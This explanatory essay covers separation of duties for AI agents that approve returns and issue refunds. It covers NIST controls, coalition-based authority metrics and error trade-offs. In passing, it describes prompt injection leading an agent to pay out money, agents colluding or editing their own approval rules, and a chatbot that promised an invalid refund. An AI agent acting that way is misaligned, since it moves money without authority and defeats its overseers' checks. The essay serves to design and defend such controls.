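# Separation of Authority Among AI Agents: Approving Returns and Issuing Refunds

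## Refunds, returns and the rule of separate duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or program should be able to complete a sensitive task alone. Accountants, who often call it segregation of duties, have long applied it to money, for example by having one clerk approve a supplier's bill and another pay it. Computer security engineers adopted the rule in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2026 finance writers and engineers are arguing that companies should apply it to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can take actions as well as answer questions. Returns at an online shop are a convenient case for examining that argument because the task is familiar, the sums are small and every step leaves a record.

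### A return from start to finish

Suppose a customer wants to return a coat bought for $90. The shop has to establish five facts to handle the request and keep its books correct.

| Step | Fact it establishes | Tool or permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks to return the coat | Someone with access to the account wants a refund on this order | A customer login and a return form |
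| The approver decides whether the return qualifies | The order exists, the return period is still open and the shop's policy covers the case | Permission to read orders and to write an approval |
| The warehouse records receipt | The coat, and not an empty box, has arrived in acceptable condition | Permission to write to the returns and stock records |
| The issuer pays | $90 has gone back to the customer's card | A credential for the payment system that covers refunds |
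| Someone reconciles payments with returns | Every refund has a matching approval and a matching coat | Permission to read all of these records and to change none of them |

The approver and the issuer can each be a person, an AI agent or a fixed program. None of the five facts follows from another. For example, an approval is a judgement about policy and isn't evidence that the parcel arrived. A warehouse scan is evidence that it arrived, but doesn't show that policy allows the return, since the customer may have bought the coat eleven months ago.

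Money moves only at the fourth step. A mistaken approval costs the shop nothing until the issuer acts on it, but an issuer whose payment credential works without an approval can lose the money on its own. Reconciliation happens after the payment, so it can uncover a refund that should not have gone out, and the shop may recover the money, but it cannot prevent the loss. Some shops pay earlier, as soon as the courier scans the parcel, and then the warehouse's check also comes too late to stop the payment.

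### What an AI agent is and how it acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In outline, the shop's model reads the customer's message and writes a structured request, such as an order lookup. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, writes the next request, and continues until the customer has an answer or there is nothing left to do.

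A tool is a function that the shop's engineers have made available to the model. Most useful tools rely on a credential, a secret key or token that another system accepts as proof of permission. The payment system checks the key but cannot check whether the reasoning behind the request was sound. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes the same combination of language models, tools, data sources and memory in its report on joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, and adds that some systems create sub-agents to carry out part of the work. When the US National Security Agency released the guidance, it listed privilege first among five risk areas. Privilege matters because, as Jing (2026) points out in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it, but they can respond to an agent's wrong action only after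 it has happened.

Shops have practical reasons to give one support agent every step. The customer wants one answer in one conversation. The agent already has the order, the complaint and the photographs, so a handover means passing all of it along and waiting. One key with wide permissions also takes less work to set up than three narrow ones. Small teams are probably the most tempted, because they have few people to divide duties among. Garner Health, a company of nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting and three in financial planning. Its finance chief says in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, generates work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

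The agent may then be able to issue refunds that the shop does not want it to issue. The shop's written instructions may limit it to refunding approved returns, while its key works for any refund on any order. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, who are lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, distinguish between system access and actual authority in this way. They advise companies to back up written instructions with technical safeguards such as permissions, approval gates and logs.

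One risk is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. A language model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any attached document as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the shop's authority. It may therefore obey a customer's note that reads like an order from a manager. If the agent that reads the note also holds the payment key, one successful deception is enough to move money. Filtering out suspicious text can help, but Jing observes that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy, for example when an agent reuses an earlier approval. In the shop, an agent could also issue a refund wrongly because it misread the returns policy.

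### Authorisation, custody and record-keeping

Under the accounting rule, one person authorises a transaction, another has custody of the money or the goods, and a third keeps the records. In the shop, these are roughly the approver, the issuer (together with the warehouse, which has custody of the coats) and whoever keeps and reconciles the books. The idea is that a thief with custody needs a false record to hide the loss, and the person who could write it has no access to the money.

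Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people, let one official hold all three functions. Rita Crundwell became its comptroller and treasurer in 1983. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*), she opened a bank account in the city's name in December 1990, controlled it alone and told nobody about it. She then stole $53.7 million over about two decades.

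Her transactions on September 8, 2009 illustrate the method. She wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two of the city's accounts and deposited both in its Capital Development Fund. Later that day she wrote a cheque for $350,000, payable to "Treasurer", and deposited it in the secret account. She made up an invoice from the State of Illinois for a sewer project to explain the payment. She then moved $225,000 to her horse-breeding business's account and used it to buy a quarter horse.

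She produced 159 such invoices for the city's auditors. This gave them paperwork to compare with the payments, but she had made both. She also picked up the city's mail so that colleagues wouldn't see the secret account's statements, and when she was away she asked a relative or another employee to set the statements aside for her.

The scheme came to light in 2011, when Crundwell took a long unpaid leave. Her stand-in requested all of the city's bank statements, found an account the mayor had never heard of, and reported it. The mayor went to law enforcement that autumn, and Crundwell was arrested in April 2012. A federal judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months, and President Biden commuted the sentence in December 2024, as Shaw Local's *Biden commutes prison sentence of Rita Crundwell* (2024) reports.

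One notorious case can't show how often separation prevents theft, but it is better evidence of where the weak point was. Dixon had invoices, auditors and budget meetings, but a second person uncovered the fraud by reading statements written by the bank, which Crundwell had hidden.

### From ledgers to computer systems

Computer scientists arrived at a similar rule. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, "separation of privilege", is that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. They credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this mattered for computers. Once the mechanism is locked, different programs, organisations or people can hold the two keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient"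 to compromise what it protects. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

The principle requires only that access depend on two or more conditions and that different parties hold the keys. It doesn't specify how the second key-holder decides, so a holder who turns the key whenever someone asks would still satisfy the principle as Saltzer and Schroeder worded it. The meaning of "parties" also matters. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for whatever a system grants permissions to, which makes it the unit of accountability as well. If two agents in the shop share one payment key, the payment system's log shows them as one principal.

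The same list includes least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. However, least privilege does not require a job to be divided. If the shop defines the agent's job as handling returns from start to finish, the agent needs nearly every permission in the table above, and an auditor applying the principle would find few to remove.

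Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that recording a breach could substitute for preventing one. Once someone has broken the security, discovery is hard to guarantee because a clever attacker can also undo the stored records of tampering, as Crundwell did with invoices and a mailbox. The shop's reconciliation has the same weakness. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of the principles as absolute, but they took a violation as a warning to review the design and make sure that someone has accounted for the trouble.

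A 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accounting version of the rule into computer security. They compared military and commercial policy and argued that most commercial systems need integrity more than confidentiality, because a business cares above all whether its records are true. Their model lets people change important data only through approved programs, so nobody edits the ledger directly. The system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data, and someone has to certify that the list separates duties properly. A person who certifies a program may not also run it. The records also have to match the world outside the computer. *Commercial Security*, a Cambridge teaching text that discusses the paper, gives the examples of counting the stock and checking the money the company holds.

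The paper soon prompted professional societies and US government bodies to hold a three-day workshop in October 1987, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's current catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, lists the rule as AC-5.

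AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separation, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation. The discussion below the control recommends dividing business functions among different individuals or roles, and keeping the staff who administer access control from also administering the audit. Because a violation can span several systems, organisations should consider all of them together. A shop would fail to do this if it separated the two roles in its returns software but gave the approver a login to the payment company's website. NIST's stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so that aim does not cover two people who work together.

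Separation of duties, under AC-5, gives the approver and the issuer different jobs but does not require two signatures on each refund. NIST lists that requirement as a different control, dual authorisation, under which a command runs only after two authorised individuals have approved it. NIST suggests that organisations consider rotating dual authorisation duties to make collusion harder, and that they consider the risk of delay where safety requires an immediate response.

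### The rule and AI agents in 2026

AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, refers to individuals and roles. NIST's least-privilege control also covers processes that act on behalf of users, but the text on separation was plainly written with staff in mind. Current proposals would extend it to software that makes decisions. PYMNTS, a payments news site, argues that the largest risk from finance agents is their authority, more than their tendency to fabricate information. In its view, an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments undoes decades of controls. PYMNTS describes an emerging rule that no single actor can request, approve and execute the movement of money. Its ranking of the risks is a forecast, but its point about permissions holds even if the forecast is wrong.

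Some products already leave payment approval to a person. ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* explains that Microsoft's Payables Agent reads supplier invoices, matches them and prepares them for approval but does not authorise the payment, although Microsoft describes the agent as able to automate accounts payable from end to end. ITWeb adds that a company still has to decide whether the human step will be a real control or a formality. Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told The Daily Upside that companies should also separate the employees who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. Clark and Wilson wanted a similar separation for people who certify programs.

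Among security engineers, Jing calls the approach a deliberate revival of a very old idea, and cites Microsoft guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. But Jing writes that the translation to agents "is not automatic". One reason, according to an industry analysis Jing quotes, is that a human cannot approve their own request, while agents can by routing it through each other. Jing's experiments leave out collusion among agents.

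Another reason for doubt is that the accounting rule relied on facts about people that nobody had to write down. Crundwell's stand-in had a separate mind and, as far as the record shows, no share in the scheme. Two agents in the shop may run on the same language model, read the same customer's message and hold keys that the same engineer issued. Clark and Wilson's model has a related difficulty because it depends on someone certifying the programs. An engineer can read and test a fixed refund program, but it is far from clear what certifying a language model would mean.

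A payment system can refuse every refund that lacks a valid approval, thousands of times a day, whereas an office worker might make an exception for a colleague. The rule might therefore hold better among agents than it did in Dixon, or the log might list two agents when there was only one check. The outcome depends on whether two AI agents, one approving and one issuing, provide two checks, and on what the shop would have to change if they do not.

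## What it means for authority to be separated

Job titles are a poor test of separation, because a shop can give its approver and its issuer different names, instructions and dashboards and still have an agent that can send money out alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing separation by outcomes. An auditor lists the outcomes that matter, such as money reaching a customer's card, and works out for each one which people and agents could bring it about between them.

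### Who has to take part

The method counts principals, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for whatever holds permissions in a system. A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome if the system's rules let them produce it without anyone else. A sufficient group may include members it doesn't need. If the issuer can pay a refund alone, the issuer and a warehouse clerk together are also sufficient. A minimal sufficient coalition is a sufficient group that could no longer produce the outcome if any one member left.

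Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a bank employee who handles a client's complaint. If nobody in the system has access to payments, no group can compensate the client. If the employee can pay directly, the employee is a coalition of one. If the employee can only request the payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the smallest coalition that can compensate the client is the two of them together. Giving the employee payment access adds an ability to the bank. Adding the reviewer keeps that ability but stops the employee from using it alone.

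Three measures can be calculated from the coalitions. In the formulas, N is the number of outcomes on the auditor's list, and R is the number of those that at least one group can produce. m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, and d(p, x) is the size of the smallest coalition for x that includes the principal p.

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| System Authority, v | The share of listed outcomes that the system can produce at all | v = R / N |
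| Authority Separation, m̄ | The average size of the smallest coalition, over the outcomes that the system can produce | m̄ = (1/R) × Σ m(x) |
| Principal Authority, a(p) | The average, over all listed outcomes, of one divided by the size of the smallest coalition that includes p | a(p) = (1/N) × Σ 1/d(p, x) |

An approver who can produce an outcome alone scores 1 for it. The score is 1/2 if the approver needs one partner and 1/3 if the approver needs two. A principal whom no coalition needs to produce the outcome scores 0.

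These scores don't have to add up to 1. Suppose the shop's owner can issue a refund alone from the payment company's website, and the approver and issuer can issue it together. The owner scores 1, and the approver and issuer score 1/2 each. Under the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a fixed total of credit among players, the owner would get 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. Chen and colleagues don't divide a fixed total, because giving the owner a login doesn't reduce what the approver and issuer can do together.

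m(x) is the size of the smallest coalition that can carry out x in any state the system's settings allow. Suppose the shop lets the approver pay refunds directly whenever the issuer's service is down. Then m for card refunds is 1, even if the service is down for only an hour a year. This count is strict, but it seems right for payments, since a faulty or deceived agent could do its damage in that hour.

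### Four ways to compensate a customer

The shop from the running example can compensate a customer by refunding the original card, paying into a bank account the customer has just supplied, giving store credit, or lowering the price on an order it has not yet charged. Suppose its engineers have set up the permissions as follows.

| Outcome | Smallest coalition | Size | Approver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
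| Refund to the original card | Approver and issuer | 2 | 1/2 |
| Refund to a new bank account | Approver, issuer and a person | 3 | 1/3 |
| Store credit | Approver | 1 | 1 |
| Price adjustment | Approver | 1 | 1 |

The system can produce all four outcomes, so v = 4/4 = 1. The average coalition has (2 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.75 members. The approver's authority is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.708, and the issuer's is 0.208.

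An approver that has misread the returns policy, or obeyed an instruction planted by a customer, can give away $90 in store credit on its own, even though no agent can refund a card alone. The customer can spend the credit on a coat and sell the coat. Store credit is therefore a side route, a way to get nearly the same result without the second party.

Suppose the engineers also require the issuer for store credit and price adjustments. The sizes become 2, 3, 2 and 2, and the average rises to 2.25. The approver's authority falls to (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 0.458, and the issuer's rises to the same figure. System Authority stays at 1 because the shop can still compensate a customer in all four ways.

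The result depends on which outcomes the auditor lists. If the auditor had listed one broad outcome, "the customer receives $90 of value from the shop", the smallest coalition before the change would have been the approver alone. Splitting authority over card refunds would not have changed that, and neither would requiring a third signature on them. Chen and colleagues show that a control raises the number of principals an outcome requires only if it closes every route that a smallest coalition can use, or makes that route require more principals. I think a broad outcome is better for finding side routes, and narrow ones are better for deciding which permission to change.

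The average also needs care because it depends on how the auditor lists and weights the outcomes. If the auditor lists Visa refunds and Mastercard refunds as two outcomes, the average in the original setup rises from 1.75 to 1.8, even though no permissions have changed. Chen and colleagues weight all outcomes equally but allow other weights. If store credit made up 60% of the value that the shop gives back, card refunds 30% and the other two outcomes 5% each, the average weighted by value would be 1.4. Auditors should examine the outcomes with a coalition of one before they consider any average.

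### Least privilege, spending caps and delegation

Least privilege can cut an agent's permissions without separating any duties. If the shop removes the approver's access to staff records, a mistaken approver can do less harm, but a refund still needs the same principals as before. Taking away the approver's payment key both applies least privilege and separates the approver from the issuer, provided the approver has no other way to access the money.

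A spending cap limits how much a principal can move. If the issuer may pay up to $100 without an approval, it can refund the $90 coat alone. Refunds up to $100 then need a coalition of one principal, and larger refunds need a coalition of two. If the cap applies only to each refund, the issuer can still move large sums by making many small refunds, since ten refunds of $90 come to $900. A cap on the daily total prevents this and limits the loss, but the issuer still acts alone below that cap.

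Caps are harder to apply when agents can start other agents, because each new agent might get a fresh allowance. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Amazon for running agents, in which a parent agent lends part of its own budget to the agents it starts, so the agents together can't spend more than the first one received. Their mathematical proof covers one batch of loans, and they acknowledge that later loans and repayments need a further argument.

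If an approver delegates its permission by starting a helper that can also approve returns, the helper can then do so without the approver. Chen and colleagues treat creating the helper as preparation, so they don't count the approver as a member of the coalition. They treat standing permission similarly. A manager who authorised all refunds under $50 last year isn't a member of the coalition for today's $40 refund unless the manager makes a fresh decision about it.

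Delegation often results in what Chen and colleagues call authority replication, the addition of a principal that can produce the same outcome alone. Suppose one issuer can pay without an approval, and the shop adds another with the same powers. The coalitions are now {issuer A} and {issuer B}. Each scores 1, and the smallest coalition still has one member. If the shop instead requires the new agent's consent for every payment, the only coalition is the pair, and each member scores 1/2. Both shops have two agents and might look identical on an organisation chart. Replication can be worthwhile for speed or for cover during an outage, but it adds another agent that can lose the money without adding a check.

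### Fixed roles and recorded histories

Security researchers distinguish two ways of enforcing separation. Static separation fixes in advance who may do which job, so an agent with the approver's role never receives the issuer's. Dynamic separation lets the same agent do both jobs on different returns but stops it from doing both on the same one.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) defines the static version exactly. A policy names the n permissions a task needs and a number k, and it holds if no k − 1 users have all n permissions between them. For a card refund, the permissions are "approve" and "issue" and k is 2, so no single principal may hold both. The paper also gives the example of a purchase with four steps (order, invoice, goods and payment) that should take at least three people. Alice and Bob each belong to two departments and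 together hold all four permissions, so the policy fails even though neither could complete the purchase alone.

Checking such policies in general is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The two-party rule is easy to check, however, because the shop only has to go through the principals one at a time and see whether any of them holds the whole set.

Li and colleagues also warn against confusing the policy with the mechanism that enforces it. A shop might forbid any agent from having both the approver role and the issuer role. If an engineer later adds the payment permission to the approver role, every agent still obeys the rule, but every approver can also issue refunds. Their check would catch this, but it covers only the permissions someone has listed as part of the task. If nobody listed store credit, the check would pass a shop whose approver can give it. AuthorityLens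 is better suited to finding the omission because it starts from the outcome and searches for routes to it.

A static check can also fail when permissions change. Li and colleagues describe Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. One remedy is to clear open tasks before changing anyone's permissions. The problem probably matters more for agents than for clerks, because software can reassign an agent's permissions in seconds, while a return may stay open for weeks.

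The other remedy is to keep a history. In *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988), Sandhu proposed attaching a history to each item. He developed the idea in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (1990) with the example of a cheque that one clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and another clerk issues. The cheque's history begins as a list of steps, each with the role it requires. As people complete the steps, the system replaces the roles with their names. If Tom prepares the cheque and Dick approves it, the system does not let Tom issue it, but Tom may issue a cheque that somebody else prepared.

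Sandhu wanted this flexibility for situations such as a supervisor filling in for a clerk at lunchtime. That is safe only if the system then stops the supervisor from approving the same voucher. Sandhu would even let a clerk take over the supervisor's signature on a completed step, without redoing the work, so that the supervisor could approve it. The record would then show the required number of people, but the transfer adds little more than a name unless the clerk checks the work before accepting responsibility for it.

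Sandhu's design also addresses side routes. He distinguishes short-lived records, such as vouchers, from lasting ones, such as accounts, and lets an account change only as a result of a step on a voucher. In the shop, no agent could edit a store-credit balance directly. The balance would change only after a return had passed through both the approver and the issuer, and the same rule would apply to card refunds and price adjustments. This is more reliable than guarding each tool separately, because a new tool would have to go through the same record.

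*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) catalogues several kinds of dynamic separation. The simplest only prevents a user from being in both roles at the same time. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't enforce separation, because the user can finish in one role, log out, and return in the other. They regard it as a form of least privilege. Telling a single agent "you are the approver" and, a minute later, "you are the issuer" has the same defect.

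A stricter kind in the catalogue bars a user from acting twice on the same item. The most flexible kind lets a user take several steps on an item, but not all of them. The order of steps can also matter. If payment came before approval, two parties would still be involved, but the money would already be gone.

Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. That objection carries less weight for agents, because they don't take breaks and a shop can start another issuer when the first is busy. Dynamic separation also depends on the system correctly recording who took each step, and Sandhu complained in 1990 that commercial products couldn't guarantee this. Fixed roles therefore look like the better default for AI agents, with a history on each return to deal with cases like Bob's.

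### Shared keys, copies and editable rules

The number of parties is sometimes unclear. Suppose the approver and the issuer are separate agents that hold the same payment key. Either can pay alone, so the coalitions are {approver} and {issuer}, and the shop has replicated its authority. Now suppose one agent has two logins, one for approving and one for issuing. Software that counts logins would find two principals. Simon and Zurko recommend grouping all of a single user's principals, because duties have to be divided between users. Under that rule, the agent's two logins count as one party.

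Fixed roles keep approving and issuing separate even when an agent can start copies of itself. A thousand copies of the approver can approve returns, but none of them holds the payment key, so a card refund still needs the issuer. This works only if a copy never receives permissions its parent lacked. In L3M, the software checks each new agent's permissions against its parent's, and no agent can grant permissions to itself. Eisenach and colleagues support both properties with machine-checked proofs about the code, although the limit on an agent and all its descendants doesn't cover permissions that a human adds later.

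Dynamic separation is more vulnerable to copying. If the only rule is that whoever approved a return may not pay the refund, a new copy of the approving agent could pay it, because the copy has no history. Chen and colleagues treat each newly started agent as a new principal, so they would count two principals for that refund even though one agent had started the other, and this count would mislead the shop. A safer rule would treat an agent and everything it has started as one party, much as Simon and Zurko group a user's logins. That rule would need a reliable record of which agent started each one, and L3M keeps such a record.

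If an issuer needs approval to pay a refund but can change the setting that requires approval, it can pay alone in two steps, so the smallest coalition that can pay is the issuer by itself. An auditor using AuthorityLens could miss this because the method holds the authorisation rules constant during an evaluation. To catch it, the auditor would have to include editing the rule among the issuer's permitted actions or list the rule change as a separate outcome.

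Sandhu considered a version of this problem for processes that run without human decisions. Other researchers had argued that one program could then prepare, approve and issue a cheque, as long as its programmer didn't also operate it. Sandhu disagreed and wanted three programs, with no programmer able to modify all three.

L3M applies a similar restriction to files of build commands. An agent may edit such a file, but only a human can approve it for use. The approval is tied to a fingerprint of the exact contents that the human read, so any edit cancels it.

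When the approver is a language model, its rule includes the written instructions it receives. An issuer that can rewrite those instructions has considerable influence over both the approval and the issuance of the refund. In L3M, only a human can publish changes to instructions that several agents share, but each agent may edit its own copy. Self-editing may suit an assistant that learns its user's preferences, but it would be too loose for an agent that approves refunds.

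### What coding agents can do alone

Chen and colleagues applied their measures to OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. All three are coding agents, which are AI agents that can read and change files and run programs on a computer. Together they offered 13 configurations, or combinations of settings. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file, changing who may read a document or deploying software. Only two were business commitments (placing an order and cancelling one), and neither was a refund. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a shop's agent could do alone, but better evidence of whether a setting's name reliably indicates who has to take part.

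The researchers wrote down what would count as completing each outcome. They then examined the source code of a fixed version of each product and tested operations in simulated environments with invented data. The table lists nine of the 13 configurations.

| Configuration | Outcomes it can produce, of 599 | Outcomes that need only one principal | m̄ | Main assistant's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
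| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
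| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

Turning on Full Access in Codex adds only two outcomes to those the assistant can produce. The larger change is that 279 outcomes no longer need a reviewer, so the share the assistant can produce alone rises from 53% to 100%. Even the 53% is strikingly high for a mode called "Ask for approval".

Codex also has a mode in which another language model, called Guardian, reviews requests in place of the user. Its counts are the same as for "Ask for approval", because Chen and colleagues count any reviewer as one principal, however careful or independent it is. They supplied the approvals themselves in the tests, so the study didn't measure whether a reviewer would refuse a request.

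Guardian can also produce 134 of the outcomes without the assistant, most of them by reading information. This brings its authority to 0.457, compared with 0.233 for a human user who only approves. The shop could make the same mistake by giving its approver a broad set of tools for investigating returns. L3M avoids it by giving its reviewing model no tools.

In OpenCode, the Plan and Build settings produced the same 537 outcomes, all of them with one principal. Plan restricts the main agent's file-editing tool, and its name suggests an agent that plans without acting, but other permitted tools led to the same results. This is the store-credit problem on a larger scale, and the main agent could also start helpers with the same reach, including one intended only for exploring code.

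Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes the general tool for running commands, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. The assistant can still produce 69 of those 76 alone, so the setting is a strong case of least privilege with very little separation. Model Review, by contrast, leaves all 552 outcomes possible and adds a reviewer to all except 11. Those 11 finish before the review takes place, much as a refund might go out before the warehouse has opened the parcel.

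If the researchers overlooked a route, these systems may be less separated than the table suggests. Another route can only add sufficient groups, so the true smallest coalition may be smaller than the reported one but never larger. The shop's 2.25 is likewise correct only if the auditor missed no shorter route to the money, and one forgotten login to the payment company's website would be enough to lower it.

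## How division limits error and misuse

A list of coalitions shows who has to take part in a refund, but not how many bad refunds the shop will avoid by dividing the work. The claim that division prevents losses depends on five premises.

1. No route to the money needs only one principal.
2. The second party can detect what the first gets wrong.
3. The two parties don't cooperate to break the rule.
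4. The refund that the issuer pays is the one that the approver accepted.
5. The losses avoided outweigh the added delay, running cost and wrongly refused customers.

### What goes wrong when a premise fails

If one principal can still reach the money alone, a mistake or a thief can bypass the shop's check. The approver's store credit was one such route, and shared control can create another. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), which analyses high-risk automated systems, argues that duplicating or dividing components inside one trust domain (roughly, the parts of a system under the same control) adds no independent member to a coalition. If one administrator's account controls both the approver and the issuer, whoever gets into that account can pay refunds alone.

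An agent with no payment key may still be able to commit a shop to paying. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 how the airline's bereavement discount worked. The chatbot wrongly replied that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused the claim, as a second party should when company policy excludes it. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay and rejected its argument that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". A shop should therefore include promises of refunds in its list of outcomes.

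The premise about detection can fail if the second party lacks the facts or doesn't look. An issuer that only confirms that an approval exists will block unapproved payments but pay every mistaken approval. Among software developers, distrust alone evidently doesn't make people check. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code, so it has an interest in the result.

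An issuer that cooperates with the approver does more damage than a careless one. A careless issuer still stops some bad refunds, but one that pays whatever the approver asks stops none, and the log shows two parties in both cases. Human clerks would usually need a bribe or a friendship to cooperate this way, while an issuing agent might need only a confident message, because it can mistake the approver's text for an instruction.

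The approver's work is also wasted if the issuer's payment differs from what was approved. Suppose the approver correctly approves an $80 refund to the original card, but the issuer sends $800, sends $80 ten times, or sends the money to a different account. Although two parties were involved, nobody checked the outgoing payment.

The premise about cost is different because the split can work as intended and still leave the shop worse off, depending on the numbers.

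### A month of 10,000 requests

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, averaging $80, and 500 of them are invalid. A checker accepts 10% of invalid requests (its false approval rate) and refuses 2% of valid ones (its false refusal rate). These figures are invented for illustration.

A checker working alone accepts 500 × 0.10 = 50 invalid requests, which costs the shop $4,000. It also refuses 9,500 × 0.02 = 190 valid requests.

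Now suppose the issuer examines every request the approver accepts and pays only if it agrees. If the two make their mistakes independently, an invalid request gets past both with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Wrong refunds fall to 5 and the loss to $400. But a valid request also has to pass both checks, which it does with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The shop therefore refuses 3.96% of valid requests, or about 376 customers.

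Independence is a strong assumption for two agents that may run on the same model. Suppose instead that each errs half the time when the other has erred. An invalid request then passes both with probability 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, which gives 25 wrong refunds and a loss of $2,000. The chance that at least one checker refuses a valid request is 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.03, which means 285 customers are wrongly refused. If the two always erred together, there would be 50 wrong refunds and 190 wrong refusals, the same as with a single checker. The value of the second check therefore depends heavily on how often two AI agents make the same mistakes, which is an empirical question.

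An issuer with independent judgement that examines only half of the approvals and pays the rest unread would leave about 28 wrong refunds and 283 wrongly refused customers. These figures are almost the same as those for an issuer that reads every approval but shares the approver's blind spots, so a manager who looked only at the monthly totals couldn't tell them apart. The two problems need quite different remedies, so the shop would have to look at which cases went wrong.

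Many more invalid requests can also get through if some requests skip the second check. If 100 of the 500 invalid requests ask for store credit, and the approver can grant it alone, 10 of those get through. Of the 400 that face both independent checks, 4 get through. The total is 14, compared with 5 if all 500 faced both checks. Dishonest customers would presumably notice that store credit is easier to get and request it more often.

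### Both must agree, or either may

Economists have studied this trade-off between errors in companies and whole economies. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that the way an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects both the mistakes they make and how those mistakes add up. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each level approves it in turn. In a polyarchy, any of several decision-makers can approve a project alone, so another may still approve a project that one has rejected. With decision-makers of the same quality, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

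A shop whose issuer reviews the approver's decisions is a small hierarchy. A shop with two agents that can each issue refunds alone is a polyarchy if customers refused by one can try the other. Chen and colleagues call this second arrangement authority replication, and it benefits anyone willing to keep asking until an agent approves the refund.

Two years later, Sah and Stiglitz extended the comparison to committees in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. They asked how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, given that more evaluation costs more. The table applies the shop's illustrative error rates to a committee of three and to the other arrangements.

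| Arrangement | Wrong refunds | Loss to the shop | Customers wrongly refused | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 50 | $4,000 | 190 | 1 |
| Two independent checkers, both must approve | 5 | $400 | 376 | 2 |
| Two checkers, both must approve, each errs half the time when the other has | 25 | $2,000 | 285 | 2 |
| Two independent checkers, either may approve | 95 | $7,600 | 4 | 1 |
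| Three independent checkers, two must approve | 14 | $1,120 | 11 | 2 |

In the table, the committee of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker, and no member can pay a refund alone. The third checker adds little work because it examines only the requests on which the other two disagree, about 460 of the 10,000. However, these are probably harder cases than average, so its error rate on them would be higher than the rate used in the table. The result also depends on three independent judgements, which may be difficult to get from AI agents if even two tend to make the same mistakes.

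With only two checkers, the shop has to weigh the value of the refunds it stops against the harm to the customers it refuses. The second independent check saves $3,600 but adds about 186 wrongful refusals, so it is worth having only if each of those refusals costs the shop less than about $19, even before paying for the check. Losing a customer for good could easily cost more than that. The shop may also care about what the customers lose. Those 186 people are owed about $14,900 in total, roughly four times what the shop saves, although some would complain and get their money.

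Correlated errors barely change this break-even point. If each checker errs in half of the cases where the other does, the second check saves only $2,000 but adds only 95 wrongful refusals, so it breaks even at about $21 per wrongful refusal.

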